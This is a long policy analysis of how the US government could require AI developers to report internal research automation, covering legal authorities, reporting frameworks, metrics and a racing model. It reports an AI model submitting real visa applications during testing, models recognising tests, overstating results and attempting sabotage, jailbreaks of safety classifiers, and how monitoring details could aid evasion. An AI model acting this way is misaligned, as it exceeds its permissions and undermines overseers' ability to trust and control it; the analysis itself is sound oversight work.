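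The administration defends its general approach on grounds of security and speed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and American leadership in AI. Officials have also argued that excessive rules would slow innovation. Axios' *AI+ Government* countered in June that the government was shaping the industry anyway, through case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

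There is a decent argument for keeping the NSA's hacking tests secret. If the NSA published them, a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a foreign state would learn which abilities worry American officials most. That argument doesn't extend to the framework's procedure, because publishing who must be consulted, how long a review lasts and how a company can appeal wouldn't help hackers.

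Confidential reporting doesn't require secret rules. Under SB 53, only the government can read companies' filings, but the law itself is public and specifies what companies must file, who receives it and what the penalties are. The strongest criticisms of the August framework therefore don't apply to a reporting duty that Congress writes in public.

### The October demand for incident reports

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The reports go to that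 committee, inside the company. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Ten days later his officials took a harder line. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

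On October 9, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and three other co-chairs, responded that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The statement cited no statute and mentioned only a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies. It set no deadline in hours or days, did not define an incident and, as Curi and colleagues noted, left enforcement and penalties unclear.

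*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted a charter at its first meeting, in mid-October, and asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force was working to a 120-day timetable. If the 120 days began at that meeting, they will end in mid-February 2027.

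The day after the meeting, the NSA and two civilian agencies published voluntary guidance that is much more precise. It defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. Hoefer notes that this applies even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies also include near-misses, and they ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and find the root cause. The July attack on Hugging Face would clearly count, whereas OpenAI could argue that the state laws didn't cover it.

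On November 12, the task force was still discussing standards for developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. In early December 2026, developers face an executive order that invites them to submit models for testing and a White House demand that they report incidents. Neither creates an enforceable duty to report or covers research progress. A company might still comply with the October demand because it wants government contracts or fears another export control. That pressure works best on companies that need the government's goodwill, and it depends on who is president.

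### What the Defense Production Act allows

The president already has some power to compel reports. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Biden used, allows the government to require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. One permitted purpose is to study whether American industry can support the national defence, which the Act defines to include homeland security and protecting critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department has used this power for decades to survey industries such as microelectronics. A question about how many of Alder's experiments its model chose would fit reasonably well, because the answer bears on how fast American industry can produce new AI systems.

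If a company asks for confidential treatment, the Act also bars officials from publishing its answers unless the president decides that withholding them would be against the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule can go to prison for up to a year.

The Act is a weaker foundation for a lasting duty. A person who wilfully refuses to answer can be fined up to $10,000, a hundredth of California's maximum, and imprisoned for up to a year. The government must first define the purpose of its inquiry and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and a new president can end any programme under it at once, as Trump did.

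No court has decided whether section 705 would support permanent quarterly reporting by a single industry. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authority from Congress before an agency takes a step of major economic or political significance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A single survey would probably survive a lawsuit. A permanent system with detailed rules would be easier to challenge, although asking only for information would help the government's case.

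The Federal Trade Commission can similarly order companies to file special reports about their business. In January 2024 it used this power to question OpenAI, Anthropic and three of their large investors about their partnerships. It could also ask how internal models affect competition between developers, but questions about weapons or loss of control would fit poorly with its role of protecting consumers and competition. The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, but the task force did not invoke the commission's powers in October.

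### Reporting and publishing under the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts accept many mandatory reports, such as tax returns and accident reports. They also usually let the government make a business publish plain, undisputed facts about its products. They are more likely to strike down a law that makes a company give opinions on a controversial subject.

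A California law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how their rules defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories, and on how they enforced those rules. The attorney general had to publish the reports. X, formerly Twitter, sued, and in September 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that these parts of the law probably violated the First Amendment, because they made the company take a position on politically contested questions. California later agreed not to enforce them.

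A law that required Alder to publish its computing power, or the share of experiments its model chose, would have a better chance in court because these are measurable facts. If Alder had to publish an opinion on whether its research endangered the public, its lawyers would cite *X Corp.* They might not win, since how a model behaves in tests is less political than what counts as hate speech, but the lawsuit could delay the law for years.

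Confidentiality doesn't entirely remove the constitutional problem. A few weeks before *X Corp.*, the same court ruled in *NetChoice v. Bonta* on a California law that made online businesses assess in writing how their services might expose children to harm. Companies had to give the assessments to the attorney general on request, and the state would have kept them confidential. The court still found the duty probably unconstitutional, because it compelled opinions about harmful content and pressed companies to censor what users could see. Reporting on AI research doesn't press companies to censor anything, so the cases are only partly comparable. Under these rulings, a confidential list of factual questions is the safest form of duty. A requirement to assess and explain catastrophic risk is somewhat more open to legal challenge, even if only officials read the answer.

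### Trade secrets in government files

A company's unpublished research methods can be trade secrets, which the Constitution protects as property. The Supreme Court established this protection in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about the test data that pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency before they could sell a product. From 1972 to 1978, the law promised to keep confidential any data that a company marked as trade secrets. The Court held that disclosing data from those years could amount to taking the company's property, for which the government would have to pay. Data submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978 had no such protection, because companies then knew that the agency might disclose it.

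A government that promises to keep research reports secret may therefore have to pay if it later decides to publish them. Congress can avoid this by stating from the start which items will become public and when.

Even clear notice might not be enough to justify publishing valuable secrets. Monsanto got permission to sell pesticides in exchange for its data, but a pure reporting duty gives a developer nothing in return. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish them. The court thought the right to sell cigarettes in the state was too little in exchange for the recipes. An AI model's training methods closely resemble those recipes. A single figure for the share of research done by AI reveals much less, although Alder could argue that it too has commercial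 value.

Individual officials also have reason to be careful. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's secrets without legal authority commits a crime and can be fired and imprisoned for up to a year.

### Requests from the public

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that someone outside the government supplied. For decades, when an agency had compelled a company to provide information, most courts let the agency withhold it only if release would cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to obtain in future.

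The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much money each shop received through food stamps, and a grocers' trade group fought the request in court. The Court held that commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether the promise is required.

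AI developers could meet this standard for most of what a research report would contain. Courts have read "commercial" broadly, so a journalist might not persuade them that an account of a model deceiving its supervisors concerns public safety rather than commerce. A company would have more trouble protecting facts it had already told customers or investors, since it could no longer claim to keep them private.

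Exemption 3 gives firmer protection. It covers records that another statute specifically protects, so the agency doesn't have to argue over whether the information is commercial or customarily private. The secrecy clause in the Defense Production Act would probably qualify. A statute passed since 2009 must expressly cite the exemption to qualify, and no agency rule or executive order can create the same protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, for example, keeps cyber threat information that companies voluntarily share with the government out of public records, and it protects those companies from some lawsuits. The Act was close to expiring in November 2026. It covers technical signs of attacks and defences against them, so it wouldn't protect a report on research progress.

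These rules protect a company's reports better than they protect the August framework. Federal agencies wrote the framework themselves, so exemption 4 doesn't cover most of it. They can withhold the classified parts, and a separate statute lets the NSA withhold information about its activities. But courts have long resisted "secret law", meaning rules that an agency applies but hides from the public. An agency must also release whatever it can reasonably separate from the secret parts. A request to the Treasury, which helped write the framework, is more likely to succeed than one to the president's closest advisers, whose offices the Act doesn't cover.

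### What Congress can see

Agencies cannot use any of these exemptions to withhold records from Congress. That rule helps committees more than individual members, who generally have no stronger right to records than anyone else. Several senators wrote to the administration to ask about the August framework, according to the Center for American Progress, but officials don't have to reply.

A congressional committee can subpoena an agency, or a company directly. The majority party usually controls that decision, and the executive branch can resist by claiming privilege, which may start a dispute that continues after that Congress ends. If the NSA holds the reports, the intelligence committees have the best chance of seeing them, in closed session, while most legislators see nothing. The Constitution protects members from prosecution and lawsuits if they reveal a secret in a floor speech, which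 gives agencies a reason to share little unless the law requires more.

### What would need a new statute

The president could restart a confidential survey without Congress, as long as the Defense Production Act remains in force. The Commerce Department could add questions about research automation to the 2024 draft and promise the companies secrecy under the Act. CAISI's voluntary tests need no new law either. These measures may be enough if the government mainly wants to know where research stands this year.

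The October demand for incident reports would need a firmer legal basis. The nearest existing statute, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, was written for organisations that suffer attacks, not for a company whose own agent attacks somebody else. Congress would have to define a reportable AI incident, set a deadline and choose a penalty substantial enough to matter to a large developer. Until then, the main federal penalty comes from the general law against lying to officials, which applies to a false report, even a voluntary one, but not to a company that reports nothing.

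Congress would also have to pass a law to keep regular reports going under the next president, or to create an AI-specific secrecy clause that satisfies exemption 3. A statute could name the committees and state agencies that may see the reports, and require officials to send Congress a regular summary so legislators would not have to fight over subpoenas. Public summaries also need legislation, which would have to limit them to countable facts and tell companies in advance what will become public.

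Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may set out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to have. The Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent. Federal agencies can promise not to use a report against the company that sent it, but they can't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so only Congress could extend that protection nationwide.

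## What would a government need to know about research progress?

If the Commerce Department added research automation to its old survey, it should choose the questions based on what officials could do with the answers.

Officials need early warning to prepare defences. If an unreleased model can break into banking software, they need to know how far it exceeds anything on sale and roughly when other people will have a model like it, because the banks have until then to fix the flaws. CAISI can't decide whether to test a model without knowing that it exists, which version the developer's staff are using, and how much it has changed since an outsider last examined it. Officials also need figures they can compare between companies and over several years to revise a standard, such as the training threshold that determines which companies the law covers.

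A government would need the most information to intervene, for example by asking a company to pause an experiment. Officials would need to know whether people inside the company still understand and control the research, and have evidence strong enough to withstand the company's objections. A high test score is a good reason to send in testers but not to halt a company's work.

### What the reporting frameworks ask for

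Two papers from April 2026 propose contents for such a report. Charnock and colleagues sort their questions into four categories: what internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and how the company governs their use. They accept that a full set of answers would cost companies something, so they pick four questions to start with:

- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
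- What safety measures are in place?
- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how would it respond?
- What proportion of changes to the systems that train new models does a human expert review, and how?

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) considers two risks, that a model misbehaves on its own and that an employee misuses it. For each, it proposes reporting evidence of means, motive and opportunity. A model's means are its abilities. Evidence of motive includes "honeypot" tests, which give the model a tempting chance to misbehave. Its opportunity depends on what it has permission to do and who is watching. The company would write a new report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model, and would have to argue that the use was safe. Delaney and colleagues designed the format so that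 one document could satisfy requirements in California, New York and the EU.

Both frameworks cover the dangers of AI better than the speed of research. A company could answer all four of Charnock and colleagues' starting questions without disclosing that its research had doubled in speed. Delaney and colleagues ask for measures of what AI contributes to research, but mainly as evidence of what a model could do if it misbehaved.

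In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how much AI research is automated, how fast the field is moving and whether people can keep up. Their main worry is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. For confidential reporting to government, they recommend four measures in particular: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI tried to subvert the research, how a company divides its computing power, and computing's share of research spending.

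None of those is among the four that Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with. They wanted questions that companies could answer easily and with little risk, while several of the measures on Chan's list are too sensitive for most companies to publish. A government that can keep secrets should start with Chan's list, because companies are least likely to volunteer that information.

### Scores of unreleased models

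The simplest figure to report is an internal model's score on a fixed set of tasks. Charnock and colleagues suggest RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. Developers already run tests like these before most releases.

Test scores can mislead in several ways. Test questions leak into training data and push the score up. Results also depend on the tools a model gets, so a company that wants its model to look harmless can test it with poor tools. Some models recognise a test and behave differently. The tasks are also tidier than real research, where goals are vague and projects run for months.

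Good tests also quickly become too easy. According to Chan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had already "saturated" all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, meaning that it scored too high for the tests to distinguish it from a better model. On a test of reproducing research results, AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later, according to an Anthropic essay reposted by 53AI. The essay concedes that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

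Even honestly reported test scores can be hard to interpret. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale of AI ability has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do, so a five-point rise near the top of a test may be a bigger or smaller improvement than five points near the bottom. The choice of measure can also affect whether progress appears to be accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted curves to four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, so a regulator relying only on the fourth would have had much less reason to worry.

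Another kind of score, pretraining loss, is available before a model is finished. It measures how well the model compresses text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that developers treat their loss curves as some of their most sensitive secrets because a curve reflects the quality of a company's data, model design and methods. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's curve. He proposed that developers adopt common limits on loss and not cross each one until they could monitor and understand their models well enough.

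In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on December 4 with Anthropic's curve, which included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, on a combined measure of ability. Kaplan warns that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to do research.

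Publishing ordinary test scores would do little harm, and companies with good scores already advertise them. But publishing early training loss figures would let rivals learn, months before a model went on sale, that a big training run had succeeded. Detailed scores for hacking or weapons work could hurt people outside the industry by showing thieves which model was worth stealing.

### Tests of research judgement

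Most of these tests measure engineering but not research taste, meaning the choice of which experiments to run. Two studies from October 2026 tried to measure something closer to research taste, and at first they seem to disagree.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks and recruited 24 human experts for comparison. The models designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so models gained no advantage from being better programmers. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. Efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

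Epoch AI set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method and still did not fully solve the task.

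The studies tested different models and probably different skills. A model can be very economical at investigating a question it is given and still be bad at coming up with new ideas. If companies could choose which kind of test to report, one could present evidence that its models had overtaken human experts, while another could present evidence that automation was years away.

In Epoch AI's study, the models' write-ups overstated their results, so a company that lets its models draft the quarterly filing needs a person to check it against the data. A test of invention also stops working once models have learned the answer. Publishing the test problems would therefore harm the regulator more than the company, and officials would need a supply of new problems that they keep private.

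### The share of computing power that AI researchers use

A company that hands research over to AI will probably spend more of its computing power on running models internally. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report what share of their internal model use goes to privileged internal models, averaged over the previous month. A company could calculate this from its computing cluster records, although Chan and colleagues note that no one has yet developed a reliable way to classify the work.

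A company could use the classification to understate the share. An agent may use little computing power itself but start an experiment that uses a great deal, so counting only the agent's own use makes the share look small. A company that also counts the experiments agents start can still lower the share by having employees start them instead. The share could also fall without any manipulation, for example if a more efficient model does the same research with fewer chips.

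OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that this measures how long the agents ran and doesn't mean that research went three times as fast. In a November update under the same title, OpenAI put the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices. Top users used as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). These figures show that researchers find agents worth using, but they include the cost of failed work.

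Chan and colleagues would also track computing's share of research spending, because that share rises when a company replaces people with AI. The figure is easy to get from the company's accounts, but it also rises when chips become more expensive or the company trains a larger model.

A company that published a detailed breakdown of its computing use would reveal its research strategy to competitors, and a sudden shift in that breakdown might push them to automate faster. Chan and colleagues suggest that the government could publish a total for the whole industry instead. But with only a handful of frontier developers, each could subtract its own figure and learn a good deal about the rest.

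### How long AI works unsupervised

A statement like "the model can work for ten hours" can refer to two different figures. The first comes from tests and is the length of task a model completes at a fixed success rate, measured by how long a person would need. METR found that Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, about the longest its tests could measure. The second comes from a company's logs and is how long agents run before a person steps in. Charnock and colleagues ask for this in rough terms, as seconds, minutes, hours or days.

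Test results are evidence of what a model could do, while logs of its runs show how much freedom the company gives it. The logs are more useful to a government deciding whether to intervene. Run length can still mislead, because an agent that runs all weekend may have been stuck for most of it. A company could also make its unattended runs look shorter by requiring someone to click "continue" every hour.

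OpenAI's November figures avoid part of this problem by counting finished work. When staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models.

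A regulator should also be careful with the trend in agents' success rate, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The rate will overstate what agents can do if researchers give them only the jobs they expect to go well. It could also stay flat while AI takes on much more of the research, if researchers respond to better models by handing over harder jobs. The company should therefore also report how many tasks it delegated and what share of its research they made up.

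The percentages are still more informative than a label. In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the November figures, the agents still failed to finish most two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. Both statements can be true because the intern works under human direction, but a filing that used only the word "intern" would have left a very different impression from one that included the percentages.

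Competitors would gain little from these figures. Publishing them would mainly risk the company's reputation, since people may not like to hear that machines with access to its training systems work overnight with nobody watching.

### Who checks the work

Code-management systems usually record who approved each change, so a company can calculate the share of AI-written changes that a person reviewed. It first needs a way to label what AI wrote, because many changes mix human and AI work.

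A team can keep the percentage of changes it reviews high while spending little time on each one. Suppose a team reviews 95% of changes, and AI then produces ten times as many changes while the team's hours stay the same. The team can still review 95% of them if it spends a tenth as long on each.

Chan and colleagues propose a better measure, though it takes more work. A company would randomly sample AI-written code and analyses, record how carefully anyone had checked each item, and track how many defects were found and when. They also suggest telling a model to sabotage research in a copy of the company's systems and counting how often a person or an automated monitor catches it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that this sabotage test mostly tests the automated monitors. It can't establish whether the people in charge understand the research,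 which officials would want to know before relying on them.

Code review also misses decisions that don't involve code, such as whether to start a large training run. Chan and colleagues would attach a short questionnaire to each sign-off, on whether AI supplied the options and whether it made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. Staff might play down AI's part to protect their reputations, but there would at least be a record that they had been asked.

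Publishing the answers would expose companies' strategy, and Chan and colleagues rate this measure as highly sensitive. Publishing the percentage of code changes that are reviewed would mostly embarrass companies with poor review practices. Publishing a list of exactly which changes go unreviewed would be more dangerous, because a malicious employee, or a model trying to avoid notice, could use it.

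### How much faster the research goes

Officials would probably most like to know how much AI is speeding up research, but this is what companies find hardest to measure. They usually survey their staff. Surveys are easy to run, but people are bad at judging their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about the same amount.

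METR (2026) also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automated it. The report relied heavily on private evidence, and METR received answers to more than two dozen questions about it.

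Staff at Anthropic put their average gain in productivity from Mythos Preview at four times, according to Charnock and colleagues. Yet Anthropic concluded that the model had not compressed two years of progress into one, which would be only a doubling. These claims are easier to reconcile than they look. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole project speeds up by

**1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

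A project might take ten weeks, half of them spent coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, those five weeks become half a week. The other five weeks, which people spend choosing experiments, waiting for results and arguing about what they mean, stay the same. The project now takes five and a half weeks, so it goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still need five weeks, so faster coding can at most double its speed.

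The formula implies that Anthropic's research as a whole would double in speed only if a fourfold gain applied to at least two-thirds of the work. Anthropic's two claims could both be right if staff were thinking mainly of the tasks they used the model for.

By the same formula, the share of the work that AI can speed up matters much more in the ten-week project than how quickly AI does the part it is already good at, so that share is probably the number a regulator should watch. Making AI twenty times faster at coding instead of ten raises the overall gain only from 1.8 to 1.9. If AI instead becomes able to do 90% of the work at the original tenfold speed, the gain rises to 5.3. Companies could estimate the share by recording how researchers spend their time, which Chan and colleagues propose to do with tracking software. Such software raises privacy problems for staff, even if companies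 share only averages.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but when coding becomes easier they tend to write more code and run more experiments, some of little value. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but that does not mean they did eight times as much research. Limited computing power can also slow research, since faster programmers still have to wait for chips. OpenAI wrote in September that its overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of activity.

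A company can also measure results instead of effort, by calculating how much less computing power it needs each year to reach the same performance. A sharp and lasting improvement would suggest that research had sped up, but it wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, because better data or a larger training run can have the same effect.

The most thorough outside attempt to assess research progress so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Despite unusually wide access, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained very unsure how to combine it. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A regulator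 should therefore expect a range and the reasons for it, since a company that reports one precise speed-up figure is probably claiming more than it knows.

### Safeguards

Information about safeguards bears most directly on whether a government should step in, because the same model can be fairly safe at one company and dangerous at another. A report can list what AI systems may do without human approval, how they are monitored, and how many times the systems have tried to subvert the company's research. It can also include results from tests in which the company tried to fool its own monitors.

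A list of safeguards is weak evidence that they work. Incident counts can also mislead, because a company that improves its monitoring will find more incidents and look worse than one that barely monitors and may report none. Officials should therefore ask how much of the AI's activity the company monitors and interpret the count accordingly. Tests in which a model is instructed to attempt sabotage are more convincing, but they measure only whether the company would catch the sabotage, not how often a model would attempt it unprompted.

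Using the same examiner at several companies makes the answers easier to compare. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR has examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all let it use their strongest internal models. This was the first assessment of internal-use risk to span several companies.

Publishing a company's safeguards in detail could harm people well beyond the company, since a thief or a rogue model could use the information to get past them. Delaney and colleagues would put everything about insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company can usually publish how it trains a model to behave well without exposing a weakness, but a description of its monitoring system might show people how to evade it.

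Giving governments private access has already helped companies fix weaknesses in their safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave American and British government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect forbidden requests. The testers found several ways around these filters, including universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of requests. The companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

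### Why a 10^26 threshold can miss the best models

These measures are useless for a model the law doesn't cover. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below the American states' threshold of 10^26 operations.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), many used considerably less, and the figure includes reinforcement learning. The word "most" allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov observed in a reply to the post that the claim is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having exceeded the threshold.

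In California, a company that has ever trained a model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer, but its quarterly summaries only have to cover internal use of its frontier models. If the company does most of its research with a smaller model, it can leave that model out. Anthropic might be regulated as a frontier developer without having to report on the model it uses most for research.

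Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also attributed much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms and warned that a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, the same as the EU's. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. He acknowledged that disclosing its training compute figures would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, which makes the disclosure more credible.

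McCandlish also argued that the Hugging Face breach fell outside the rules because they rely on the threshold. A lower threshold might not have brought it under them, since Arnold and Llerena found that the breach arguably didn't meet the state laws' definition of an incident either.

Lowering the threshold also helps only for a limited time. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take little more than 10^25 in two years. Research automation could shorten that period, because AI systems that find better algorithms reduce the compute that the next model needs, and the threshold would then be least effective when governments most needed the reports.

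A law based on a company's total spending, rather than on its individual training runs, would easily cover Anthropic, however efficiently it trained each model. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

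Training compute still has one advantage, because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. A compute threshold is therefore worth keeping, alongside spending or revenue, as one way to decide which companies must report. Once a company has to report, its filing should cover every model that does a substantial part of its research, whatever the model's size.

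### Two filings from Alder

Suppose Alder, the invented company whose new model took over most of its research in March, has to answer a standard set of questions each quarter, using averages for the last month of the quarter. Averages over all three months would include January and February, when the model was not yet in use, and make the change look much smaller.

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
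| Best internal model's score on a fixed set of research tasks | 91% | 93% |
| Experiments that AI chose | 55% | 85% |
| Share of research compute used by agents and the experiments they start | 35% | 70% |
| Typical time an agent works before a person steps in | 2 hours | 9 hours |
| AI-written changes to training code that a person reviewed | 94% | 95% |
| Typical time per review | 12 minutes | 3 minutes |
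| Share of the original work that AI speeds up | 50% | 80% |
| Average speed-up of that share | 8 times | 8 times |
| Planted sabotage attempts that Alder caught | 18 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

By the formula, Alder's research went from 1.8 times its original speed to 3.3 times. AI is no faster at the tasks it speeds up than it was in March, but it now speeds up far more of the work. An official who looked only at the test score and the review rate would miss the increase, because the test is close to its ceiling and reviewers now spend a quarter as long on each change.

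The fall in detected sabotage is the most worrying change but also one of the least certain. There were only 20 attempts each time, so chance could explain much of the fall, and Alder may have made the June attempts harder to spot. The shorter reviews could be harmless too if AI now submits its work in smaller pieces.

These figures would justify testing the June model, warning the agencies that defend computer networks and asking to see a sample of the three-minute reviews, but they would not by themselves justify asking Alder to stop. Nobody has settled what level would, and *Comprehension Audits* points out that even the companies that publish measures like these have not proposed levels at which they would limit their own research. The sample of reviews could tell the government more than another quarter's figures would. If Alder's reviewers can explain what the changes do and why they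 approved them, people are still in charge of the research. Otherwise, the 95% review rate is very little evidence that they are.

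## Does publishing progress create dangers that confidential reporting avoids?

If Alder's March and June figures were public, its competitors would know that AI now chooses 85% of the company's experiments and that its research runs at more than three times its old speed. People who want to keep such figures confidential expect rivals to cut corners on safety to catch up, and expect thieves and hostile states to exploit any technical detail. They also argue that a company's research is its property and that companies will tell a regulator things they would never publish.

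The worry about racing has the most theory behind it, but it rests on assumptions that are easy to miss until someone writes them as equations.

### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

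Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum µ, the more capability matters compared with corner-cutting. At µ = 2, the capability gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

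Cutting safety slightly makes any team more likely to win but makes its victory more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. With two teams, the equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose neither team knows any capability, even its own. Each has an even chance of winning, so cutting safety by a small amount ε lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The cut also raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the safety level *s*. The two effects balance when *es*/µ = 1/2, so both teams choose *s* = µ/(2*e*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

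If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, a strong team can be safer because it will probably win anyway. Its chance of winning is *x*/µ, so it now loses ε*x*/µ from the tiny cut in safety. The gain is ε*es*/µ(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Stronger teams give up some of their advantage to be safer, which bunches the scores together and makes a small cut more likely to move a team past a rival. Setting the loss equal to the gain gives *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), again up to a limit of 1.

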